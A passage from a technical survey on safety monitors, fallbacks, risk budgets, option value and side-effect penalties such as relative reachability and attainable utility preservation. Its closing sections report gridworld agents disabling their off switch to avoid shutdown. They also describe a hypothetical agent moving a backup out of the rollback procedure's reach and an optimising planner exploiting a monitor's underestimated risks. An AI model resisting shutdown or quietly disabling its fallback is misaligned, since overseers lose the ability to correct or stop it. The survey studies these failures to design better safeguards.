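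Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduce the computation by assuming that the robot knows where each move leads and is uncertain only about which places are safe. The robot starts in a set of places known to be safe and can add another only if it is very probably safe, the robot can reach it, and there is a way back through safe places. Finding the way back is an ordinary route search. The method needs no fallback designed in advance, but it needs safety to vary smoothly, so that measurements in one place help predict safety nearby.

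#### Searching for an undo sequence

Finding a way to reverse an action is hard even without uncertainty. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *On Reversing Actions*, describe the problem as finding which action sequences an agent can undo and which are "committed choices". In the standard form of the problem, each state is a list of facts that are true or false, and each action requires some facts and changes others. Twenty facts allow about a million states.

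Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, show that deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning in general. Their proof adds two actions to an arbitrary planning problem. The first leads from a special state to the problem's initial state, and the second from any goal state back to the special state. The first action is then reversible if and only if the planning problem has a solution.

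Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, extend the analysis to actions with several possible outcomes. They distinguish weak reversibility, where the undo might work, from strong reversibility, where it works whatever happens. A monitor that promises safety needs the strong form. Together with the results of Faber and colleagues and the extension to general types of action, this gives the following picture:

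| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there one fairly short undo sequence for every state? | NP-complete |
| Is there an undo sequence of any length? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is there a guaranteed undo if outcomes vary? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is a general type of action reversible, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is it reversible for any set of objects, in any describable set of states? | Undecidable |

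Each of the first four classes is believed or known to be harder than the one before. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem. These classes describe worst cases, and many practical questions, such as whether a file has another copy, are easy.

A fixed fallback makes the question easier to answer because the monitor does not have to search. If a rescue takes 30 steps, the monitor makes 30 predictions. If it had to find the rescue itself, with ten possible actions at each step, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences, although good search methods can often rule out most of them. Uncertainty also makes simulation require more computation. With two possible outcomes at each step, a 30-step rescue has over a billion possible paths, so the monitor has to calculate a range that contains them all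 instead of following each one.

Finding an undo sequence may take a long time, but the monitor can test a proposed one by simulating it from the present state. The monitor can therefore leave the search to an untrusted program, as in Mehmood and colleagues' black-box design.

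## When recovery is only probable

The induction argument works because the monitor approves an action only if every state it might lead to is recoverable. In some systems, no useful action passes that test. A gust could always exceed the limit the drone's designers assumed, so every flight has some chance of ending in the sea. The monitor then has to approve actions after which the fallback will only probably succeed, and the small chances of failure add up over a run.

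Suppose each step has an independent 0.1% chance of taking the system out of the recoverable set. The chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of losing the fallback within those steps is about 63%. A monitor that checks ten times a second completes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

The 63% depends on independence. If the 0.1% at every step comes from the same hidden fault, such as a defective battery in one drone out of a thousand, the risk for the whole run is also 0.1%. If the failures never coincide, the risks add up to 100%. Whatever the dependence, the total cannot exceed the sum of the single risks:

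P(failure at any step) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Mathematicians call this the union bound.

### A fresh threshold at each step

Suppose the monitor approves any action that would leave the fallback with at least a 95% chance of success. The planner proposes an action with a 4% chance of leading to ruin, a state from which the fallback cannot recover. Otherwise, the action leads to a state from which recovery is certain. The fallback's chance of success is therefore 96%, so the monitor approves. If the system avoids ruin, the planner can propose the same action again, and the monitor will approve it again. After 50 such actions, the chance of having avoided ruin is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%.

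This kind of loss does not show in the state, unlike the charge that the drone uses on a leg. A system that has survived 49 gambles may be in the same state as one that has taken none. To limit the total risk, a monitor therefore needs a record of the risk already taken, which it did not need when recovery was certain. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition avoids the problem by applying to a whole exploration policy.

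Control engineers distinguish between stage-wise limits, which apply to each step separately, and mission-wide limits, which apply to the whole run. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) describes mission-wide limits as arguably more meaningful but harder to handle. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) explains that these limits require probabilities for entire trajectories.

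Reinforcement learning researchers, who call such monitors shields, have run into the same problem. A δ-shield blocks any action much riskier than the safest one available in that state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a δ-shield allows two actions that together exceed a 10% limit on total risk.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

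The simplest remedy is to divide a risk limit for the whole run equally among its actions. With a 5% limit and 50 actions, each action gets 0.1%. The monitor approves an action only if the chance that either the action or the rescue after it fails is at most 0.1%. If the fallback is certain to work at the start, the total risk is at most 5% by the union bound. But designers must know the number of actions in advance, and longer runs leave a smaller share for each action. With 1,000 actions, each would get only 0.005%.

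If nobody knows how long the run will last, the allowance can shrink so that its sum stays bounded. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give the example

ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

where ε is the limit for the whole run and t counts the steps from zero. Over infinitely many steps, these allowances add up to exactly ε. With a 5% limit, the first action may have a risk of 3.04%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The run can last forever, but after a while the monitor blocks almost anything with a risk.

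Both schedules waste allowance, because a harmless action uses up its share just as a dangerous one does. A risk budget carried in the state falls only by the risk that the planner takes. Suppose the budget is q, and an action leads to ruin with probability p and otherwise to a state in which recovery is certain. If the system avoids ruin, the remaining budget is

q′ = (q − p) / (1 − p).

A single 4% action reduces a 5% budget to 1.04%, so the monitor rejects a second one. The table compares the rules for a planner that proposes only 4% actions and for one that proposes only actions with a 0.05% chance of ruin:

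| Rule, with a limit of 5% | 4% actions approved | 0.05% actions approved | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh threshold | All | All | Any, but the total risk has no limit |
| Equal split over 50 actions | None | 50 | At most 50 actions |
| Shrinking allowance | None | The first 7 | Any |
| Budget in the state | 1 | The first 102 | Any |

#### Which risk to subtract

In these examples, recovery is certain unless the action leads to ruin. More often, the fallback itself can fail. Suppose that throughout part of the drone's mission, its flight home would have a 1% chance of failing. If the monitor subtracts that 1% from a 5% risk budget at every approval, five approvals use up the budget, even though the drone will fly home only once. Goodall and Belardinelli call this double-counting.

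Their alternative is to subtract only the chance that the next state breaks a safety requirement. This misses delayed failures. A drone with too little charge to get home is still in the safe set, so an action with a 4% chance of leaving it in that state has no immediate risk. The budget stays at 5%, and the monitor approves the action every time, just as it did with the fresh threshold.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both errors. Let β(x) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x that any way of acting can achieve. It is 100% in a ruined state. With each action, the planner must assign a budget q′(x′) to every possible next state x′, such that

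Σ P(x′) q′(x′) ≤ q, and q′(x′) ≥ β(x′) for every x′.

A ruined state needs a budget of 100%, so an action with a 4% chance of ruin immediately uses 4 percentage points of the budget. In the other example, β stays at 1% while the drone flies on, so the monitor does not count the risk of the flight home again. The initial budget limits the total risk of a run, however long it lasts.

The proof still holds if β is too high, as long as each state has some action after which the average β is no higher than before. A designer with a fixed fallback could therefore use that fallback's probability of failure as β. But β must never be too low, and the standard way to calculate it approaches the true value from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that also give an upper bound.

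#### Why the planner has to divide the budget in advance

Heck and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees only the run so far cannot always keep every planner within the limit without interfering with some planner that would have stayed within it anyway. In their example, the limit is 50%, and the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, the planner can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to lead to ruin. A planner that would choose ruin in only one state meets the limit, but a planner that would choose it in both does not. The monitor sees only the state that occurs, so it cannot distinguish between these planners.

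With explicit budgets, the planner has to assign 100% to one state and 0% to the other before either occurs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove that their monitor permits the best of all safe plans, if β is exact. Without declared budgets, the monitor has to rely on an assumption about the other branches. In Heck and colleagues' tests, monitors that assumed the worst allowed no more than a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, while those that assumed the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

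#### What the budget costs

The budget method requires known probabilities, and it gives the planner more to learn. In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a grid with lava in the way. Each move had a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction, and the limit was 1% for an episode of up to 600 steps. The monitor kept the robot within the limit during and after training, but learning took much longer than without a monitor.

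Goodall and Belardinelli later compared the budget method with their own monitor, which tests each action against an allowance. Both monitors knew the exact probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | Allowance per action: score, safety | Budget in the state: score, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
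| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
| Pacman | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

The budget method permits more plans in theory but scored lower on every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the lower scores to its larger set of choices. Two of the safety figures are slightly below the requirement, but by no more than their reported margins of error.

*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget but does not need a known model. The budget limits the expected discounted cost, which gives later harm less weight. Its two conditions on the budget hold only approximately.

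### Recovery-based shielding with Gaussian processes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, also by Goodall and Belardinelli, applies the union bound to a system whose behaviour the monitor has to learn. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and this uncertainty is greater where the model has little data.

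The method simulates one action by the planner and then the fallback. A state is ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays safe and reaches the terminal set within N steps. This probability accounts for disturbances and measurement noise. At step t, the planner may act only if the state is ε_t-recoverable. If the run starts in the terminal set and the allowances ε_t add up to ε, the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε.

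To apply this test, the monitor calculates an ellipsoid of likely states for each of the N steps. It approves the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last also lies in the terminal set. The guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the predicted states are roughly normally distributed.

Small risks also add up inside this check. For an allowance of 0.01%, the ellipsoid extends 3.72 standard deviations from the mean, which is enough for one limit on one quantity at one moment. But the proof requires the ellipsoid to contain 99.99% of the probability, and with two quantities it leaves out about 0.1%, ten times the allowance. The rescue also has to stay safe at all N steps together. A strict guarantee would need larger ellipsoids.

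Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. By the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 100% on every task, although there were violations earlier, while the model was still inaccurate. The table compares four of the tasks with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a learning method that limits violations only on average:

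| Task | Guaranteed safety | Shield: score, safety | CPO: score, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 98% | 30.7, 100% | 152, 98.0% |
| Driving up a hill | 90% | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% |
| Avoiding a badly placed obstacle | 98% | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% |
| Hopping robot | 90% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% |

Staying safe greatly reduced the score on the cart task but did not reduce it on the hill task. The hopping robot was allowed a 0.01% risk of failure at each of 1,000 steps, which adds up to at most 10%, so the guarantee of safety was 90%. The shield intervened at every step, so the result shows that the fallback could keep the robot upright, but not that the monitor could safely let the planner act.

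### A noisy room and a road junction

Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured how many of the planner's actions are blocked by a limit on risk over the whole run. Their fallback chooses the action with the lowest risk at each step. Before approving an action, the monitor multiplies the probability of having avoided the unsafe set at each step so far by the probability that the new action, followed by the fallback, will avoid it for the rest of the run. It approves the action only if the product is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the limit on the total risk.

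In one test, a heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21°C for six hours, with a limit of 1%. The planner always tried to leave the heater off. In a second test, a traffic light had to keep a stretch of road from filling up for more than 13 hours, with a limit of 0.05%. Zhong and colleagues simulated each test a million times:

| | Room | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stayed safe, planner alone | 0% | 0% |
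| Runs that stayed safe, fallback alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Runs that stayed safe, with the monitor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Planner's actions approved | 19% | 8.5% |

The monitor used nearly all the permitted risk in both tests and still blocked most of the actions. Much of the blocking was due to the planners, which would have made every run unsafe without the monitor.

The length of the run matters here because the noise can be arbitrarily large. Even the fallback fails eventually, so the probability of failure can't stay under any limit below 100% forever. Zhong and colleagues therefore choose the longest run for which the fallback alone would meet the limit from every safe state, which was 40 steps for the room and 8,186 for the road.

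Their theorem states that the total risk stays within the limit, but the monitor's record of past risk includes only the chance of entering the unsafe set directly. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the planner has already taken an action with a 0.5% chance of immediate failure. It now proposes an action that leads half the time to a state with an unavoidable 1% risk and otherwise changes nothing. The product is 0.995 × 0.995, just over 0.99, so the monitor approves. If nothing changes, the product is the same the next time, so the planner can repeat the action until the system reaches the riskier state, which brings the total risk to about 1.5%.

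### How well anyone can know a small probability

All these remedies need the probability of rare failures, which is hard to estimate, and errors in the estimate add up across actions. If a monitor approves 1,000 actions with an estimated risk of 0.005% each, the estimated total risk is about 5%. If the true risk is 0.02% each, the total is 18%.

A monitor can estimate an action's risk by simulating it many times. For every action it checks, it needs about 46,000 simulated rescues without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 0.01%. Goodall and Belardinelli used up to 5,000, which is only enough to show that the risk is below about 0.1%. On a balancing task with 100-step rescues, the simulations took 116 seconds per check, compared with 6.5 seconds for the Gaussian calculation.

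The Gaussian calculation is faster because it assumes the shape of the distribution, including the probabilities of rare outcomes at its edges. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this assumption with 5,000 samples at each predicted step. In the first obstacle task, the samples failed the test for a normal distribution at every step from the 12th to the 20th. Goodall and Belardinelli consider most of the deviations negligible and suggest that their approximate sampling may have caused some of them. Even if the samples had passed, the test would have provided little evidence about outcomes with a probability of 0.01%, because 5,000 samples contain an average of only 0.5 such outcomes.

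A monitor can also learn the probabilities by counting what happens after each action. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this is sufficient if the system has tried every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, apart from a constant factor. Here H is the number of steps within which danger must show, ε′ is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the estimates are wrong. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, an error of 0.1% and δ at 1%, this comes to about 10¹¹ trials of each action in each state. Fewer may be enough in practice, but some of the trials would have to include the dangerous actions that the monitor is there to prevent.

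An optimising planner makes the monitor's errors worse. If the monitor overestimates the risk of some actions and underestimates the risk of others, the planner will find more opportunities among the underestimated ones. The monitor can therefore underestimate the average risk of the actions it approves, even if its average error over all actions is zero.

Designers can use an upper bound on each risk instead of the best estimate. The monitor then blocks more actions, especially where it has little data. This works best for risks that people can measure repeatedly, such as gusts or sensor noise. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a failure is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. A weather station can record 30,000 gusts, but few operators could fly that many rescues with a real drone.

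## Recoverability as option value

When no action guarantees that the fallback will work, a designer has to decide how much of its chance of success to give up, and in return for what. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. They use the term "option value" for how much it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known.

### A road through a forest

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) analysed projects that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. Henry's example is a ring road through public forest near Paris. The value of keeping the forest is uncertain, but the authorities may learn more about it later. If they replace each uncertain benefit with its average, they will build too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The prospect of learning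 favours the choice that keeps options open, which economists call the irreversibility effect.

Suppose building the road now brings 1 unit of benefit in the first period and 6 in the second. If the authorities wait, they get nothing in the first period. In the second, the forest is worth either 10 units or 0, with equal probability, and they can still build the road and get 6 instead.

| Choice | Average total benefit |
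|---|---|
| Build now | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 6, from building later |
| Wait and learn what the forest is worth | ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 |

If the authorities will learn nothing, they should build now. If they will learn the forest's value in time, they should wait.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define option value as the gain from learning for someone who has waited. Let θ be the unknown fact, and let B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land. Then

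OV = E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]).

In the example, the option value is 8 − 6 = 2, so the authorities should build now only if doing so gains more than 2 in the first period. Option value in this sense is never negative, because a choice made with more information is, on average, at least as good as one made with less.

Many economists call this quantity quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment.

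Option value also differs from the ordinary value of information. The promise of learning raises the best achievable result from 7 to 8, so the information is worth 1. It is worth 2 only to authorities who have already decided to wait. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call option value a conditional value of information and prove that it is at least as large as the unconditional one. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* adds that some of the results change when the authorities can develop any fraction of the land.

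Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the calculation with a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico and might allow farmers to grow corn as a perennial. They assume a 25% chance that preserving its habitat brings any benefit. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate advantage is greater than that. The probabilities are invented, so the example doesn't estimate what the habitat is worth.

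### When learning does not favour waiting

Waiting has option value only if it brings useful information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Even useful information may not be worth the delay. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

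Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the authorities learn equally fast whether or not they build. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the case in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, produces the information. In that case, the irreversibility effect can disappear.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether better information always favours the more flexible choice. It does when the only choices are to commit fully or not at all, and also in a model where a government decides how much farmland to pave for highways. In that model, the more the government expects to learn, the less it paves at first.

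With saving, by contrast, the prospect of learning more about investment returns before investing has two opposing effects. It gives people a reason to save more, because spending is irreversible and saving keeps options open. It also gives them a reason to spend more now, because better information makes each unit of savings more useful. In Epstein's model, the second effect is stronger when relative risk aversion, a measure of how much a person dislikes proportional swings in spending, is greater than 1.

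For example, suppose a person spreads 100 units of wealth over three periods without discounting the future. Savings earn nothing at first, then either double or halve with equal probability. The prospect of learning the return in advance raises first-period savings from 68.0 to 68.6 if the person's relative risk aversion is 0.5, but lowers them from 67.9 to 67.6 if it is 2.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. The effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift benefits between periods, but holds whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility.

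Option value is a reason to preserve some slack, but the prospect of learning does not always justify preserving more. If a better map will let the drone finish its survey with less charge, the planner can use more charge before the map arrives.

### The fallback as a right to switch

A fallback makes it possible to learn while acting, because the monitor can stop a plan that goes wrong. The authorities in the forest example had no such option, because they could not reverse their decision once they had built the road.

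Suppose a plan gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise, and switching to the fallback in time yields 0. Without a fallback, the plan is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

on average. If the monitor notices every failure in time, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the right to switch is worth 10. If it notices four failures in five, the remaining failures cost 2 on average. The plan is then worth 7 and the right to switch 8.

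One unit of this value requires no information, because the plan loses 1 on average and cancelling it at the start avoids that loss. With perfect detection, the other 9 units are option value in Fisher and Hanemann's sense. If the monitor never learned of a failure until it was too late, the fallback would be useful only for cancelling the plan at the start.

False alarms reduce the value because they stop plans that would have succeeded. If the monitor notices a share r of failures and also stops a share f of good runs, the right to switch is worth

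10r − 9f.

A monitor that stops every run has r = 1 and f = 1, and the value falls to 1, the same as cancelling at the start.

#### Ten shortcuts

The fallback may also fail when it takes over. With no false alarms, the right to switch is worth 10rq, where q is the probability that the fallback works. Suppose r is 1 and q starts at 100%. The planner can take up to ten shortcuts, such as skipping a backup. Each shortcut gains 1.5 whatever happens to the plan and lowers q by ten percentage points.

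The plan fails 10% of the time, so each shortcut adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 to the expected loss. A monitor that values the fallback this way approves the shortcut because its gain of 1.5 is more than 1, and it approves the other nine for the same reason. Together the ten shortcuts gain 15 and add 10 to the expected loss, and the fallback no longer works.

If the plan fails 20% of the time, each shortcut has an expected loss of 2. All ten together would have an expected loss of 20 and a gain of 15, so the monitor approves none. If the failure risk drops below 15%, it approves all ten.

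The result is all-or-nothing because each shortcut brings the same gain and incurs the same penalty, however little of the fallback is left. If the gains instead fell from 1.9 to 0.1 in steps of 0.2, a penalty of 1 per shortcut would stop the planner after five, with q at 50%. The stopping point would depend on the size of the gains, and the rule would not keep the fallback at any particular level.

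A poor monitor also lowers the expected loss from taking a shortcut. With an 18% failure risk and perfect detection, each shortcut has an expected loss of 1.8, so none is worth taking. If the monitor notices only four failures in five, the fallback is triggered in time to help less often, and the expected loss falls to 1.44. The rule then approves all ten shortcuts. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes a weakness in the monitor a reason to give up the fallback as well.

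#### A price or a constraint

Now suppose the designer instead requires q to stay at or above 60%, which allows four shortcuts. Their net value depends on the plan's failure risk:

| Shortcuts taken | 10% risk | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | +2 | −2 | −10 |
| Ten | +5 | −5 | −25 |

A penalty based on the true risk selects the best row in each column. But if the designer sets it for a 10% risk and the true risk is 40%, the loss is 25. The constraint limits the loss to 10, but it gives up 3 units of gain if the risk is 10%.

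The price also does not account for what the designer may learn. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. At the average of 15%, the shortcuts exactly break even, so the price is no reason to refuse them. But if a test will reveal the true risk, the designer can wait, then take all ten shortcuts if the risk is 10% and none if it is 20%. This is worth 2.5 on average, so waiting is better unless the delay loses more than that.

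People who know the risks, bear the losses themselves and can survive them have good reason to want a price on losing recovery options rather than a ban. For example, if a company can rebuild a test database in an hour, a rule against deleting the last copy would take up storage and prevent little harm.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make a related argument for penalizing irreversible actions rather than forbidding them. A robot fetching something should walk around a vase in its way, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A constraint against irreversible actions rules out the omelette as well as the broken vase, while a penalty can be large enough to protect the vase and small enough to allow the omelette.

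People who bear the losses without sharing the gains have good reason to want a constraint. If an operator pays only 40 of the 100 units lost in a failure, each shortcut adds 0.8 to its expected loss at a 20% failure risk. The operator takes all ten shortcuts, leaving other people with an expected loss of 12. In principle, making the operator pay the full 100 would solve this, but no payment can if the failure kills someone or bankrupts the operator.

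An untrusted planner gives designers another reason to use a constraint on q. A penalty for lost reliability requires an estimate of how often the planner's plans will fail, but a constraint requires only an estimate of how well the fallback works, so it makes safety less dependent on the planner. Designers can still use a penalty to choose among the actions the constraint permits. As with the risk budgets for whole runs, they have to apply the limit to the fallback's total loss of reliability, not to each shortcut separately.

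### Relative reachability

Both a penalty and a constraint require a measure of what an action takes away. In the shortcut example, that measure was the fallback's chance of working. AI safety researchers have looked for more general measures, which would discourage a planner from doing damage its designers had not thought to list.

Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed relative reachability. Let reach(x, y) be the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is at most 1. When γ equals 1, reach(x, y) is simply the best possible chance of ever getting from x to y. The penalty compares the present state s with a baseline state s′:

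d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

where the sum covers every state y, and |S| is the number of states. The planner's reward falls by β times this penalty, so β sets the price.

This handles the earlier example of the file with two copies, which has four states: both copies, only A, only B, or none. If γ is 1, deleting A incurs no penalty, because every state can still be reached from copy B. Deleting B afterwards makes three of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4.

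Krakovna and colleagues wanted the penalty to grow with the damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the baseline state is still reachable, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where a robot had to push a box out of its way, that measure failed with every baseline. Pushing the box to the side and pushing it into a corner were both irreversible, so both received the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more because that push made more states unreachable.

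But the growth can be very uneven. Suppose a room has ten vases that nobody can repair, and the state records only which are intact, so there are 1,024 states. If γ is 1, breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable and adds a penalty of 1/2. The second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds 1/1,024. If the vases were ten backups, destroying the last one would add the smallest penalty.

#### What to compare with

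The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares:

| Baseline | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the beginning | The planner takes a dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner cannot eat it |
| Inaction | The state if the planner had never acted | The planner saves a vase for a reward, then puts it back on the belt to break |
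| Stepwise inaction | The state if the planner had skipped its last action | Neither problem occurs |

The starting-state baseline treats the eaten meal as damage, even though the planner did not cause it. The inaction baseline keeps penalizing the planner for rescuing the vase, because the vase would have broken if the planner had not acted. Some versions of the penalty avoided the second problem by not penalizing reversible actions.

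Stepwise inaction works only if doing nothing is harmless. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so the penalty for spilling coffee in it disappears. Similarly, if "doing nothing" means the drone flies straight on, the planner incurs no penalty for flying outward, although every kilometre uses 4 units of slack. Comparing each action with what the fallback would do instead would fix this, because the flight home uses no slack.

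### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalised the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, known as AUP, gives the planner a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the planner could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

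Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the planner maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task. Scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which measures how well the planner could pursue the auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. Dividing by it stops the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. It would also largely remove the discount on later vases. If each auxiliary goal is to be in one particular state, every broken vase removes about half of what the planner can still achieve, so each costs about the same.

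The auxiliary goals do not have to include the one the designers really care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and argued that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve many others. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in their tests.

They compared versions of the method in five gridworlds. The planner had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone:

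| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, without planning ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
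| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In this comparison, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalised only decreases. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their design choices, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about which measure of lost options is better. The worlds were also tiny, and each was designed to test for one mistake. Exact relative reachability can't be used in much larger worlds because it requires a value for every pair of states, whereas AUP needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal.

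The off-switch test shows why comparing outcomes after one step may not be enough. The switch ended the episode unless the planner disabled it within two steps. A planner that did nothing on the first step could still disable the switch on the second, so waiting hardly changed what it could achieve. In a simplified version where the one auxiliary goal is to stay on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch at once. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty should have been 250. The full method avoids this error by simulating several more steps of doing nothing after each choice, then comparing the results.

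*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to choose λ. It replaces the auxiliary values with any scoring function and adjusts λ during operation using conformal methods, which set a threshold from observed results. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee is useful for mistakes that a system can survive and learn from, but it offers less protection against a loss that can happen only once, because a low average rate does not prevent it.

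### Counting options is not enough

A planner can preserve many options and still destroy the only safe one. Suppose a server can reach 1,000 configurations, and only one of them is known to be safe. Deleting the files for that configuration makes one state in 1,000 unreachable, so relative reachability assigns a penalty of 0.001. It assigns a penalty of 0.5 for deleting 500 faulty configurations, although this does no harm.

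Turner and colleagues argue that goals are linked, which would offer some protection. Pushing a crate into a corner interferes with many possible goals, so the damage shows up even when goals are chosen at random. But very few possible goals may depend on the safe configuration. Success with five random goals in a gridworld is therefore weak evidence that the method would protect a particular backup.

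The opposite error occurs when an action is safe because it gives up options. A drone that lands at base and shuts down can reach almost no other state, but it is in the terminal set. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and therefore removed every auxiliary option. The reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which was only 0.33 at their usual λ of 0.67, and the planner never finished when λ was above 1.

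Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. If designers put all the weight on the terminal set and count only routes that stay safe, the measure becomes the best possible chance of reaching safety. It would then detect the loss of the server's last safe configuration, and it would not penalize a drone for landing permanently. But designers would have to specify which states were safe, and the general measures were meant to make that unnecessary.

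### Whose options count

Even with those weights, the measure assumes the best possible policy, which the fallback may not be able to carry out. Suppose the planner has learned to fly the drone home using 1 unit of charge per kilometre, while the fallback still needs 2. After flying straight out for 30 kilometres, the drone has 40 units left, exactly enough for the planner to bring it home with 10 to spare. A penalty for losing the ability to return would be zero up to that point, but the fallback could no longer bring the drone home safely once it was more than 22.5 kilometres out.

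A software agent could create the same gap by moving the only backup to a folder that the agent can read but the fallback, a rollback procedure, cannot. The agent's own options hardly change because it can still restore the system, but the fallback no longer can.

The conflict is sharpest when the fallback turns the planner off. Shutdown removes all the planner's options, so a planner that values them has a reason to prevent it. Turner and colleagues found that penalizing only decreases in options does not discourage the planner from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding it leaves more options than accepting it. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, the planner disabled the off switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility penalties when these counted only decreases.

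AUP also penalises increases in an agent's abilities, so escaping shutdown counts as a large change. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the method in wider work on stopping AI systems from acquiring power. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalising increases can also hinder improvements that people want. The agent that moved the backup would still incur almost no penalty, since its own abilities did not change.

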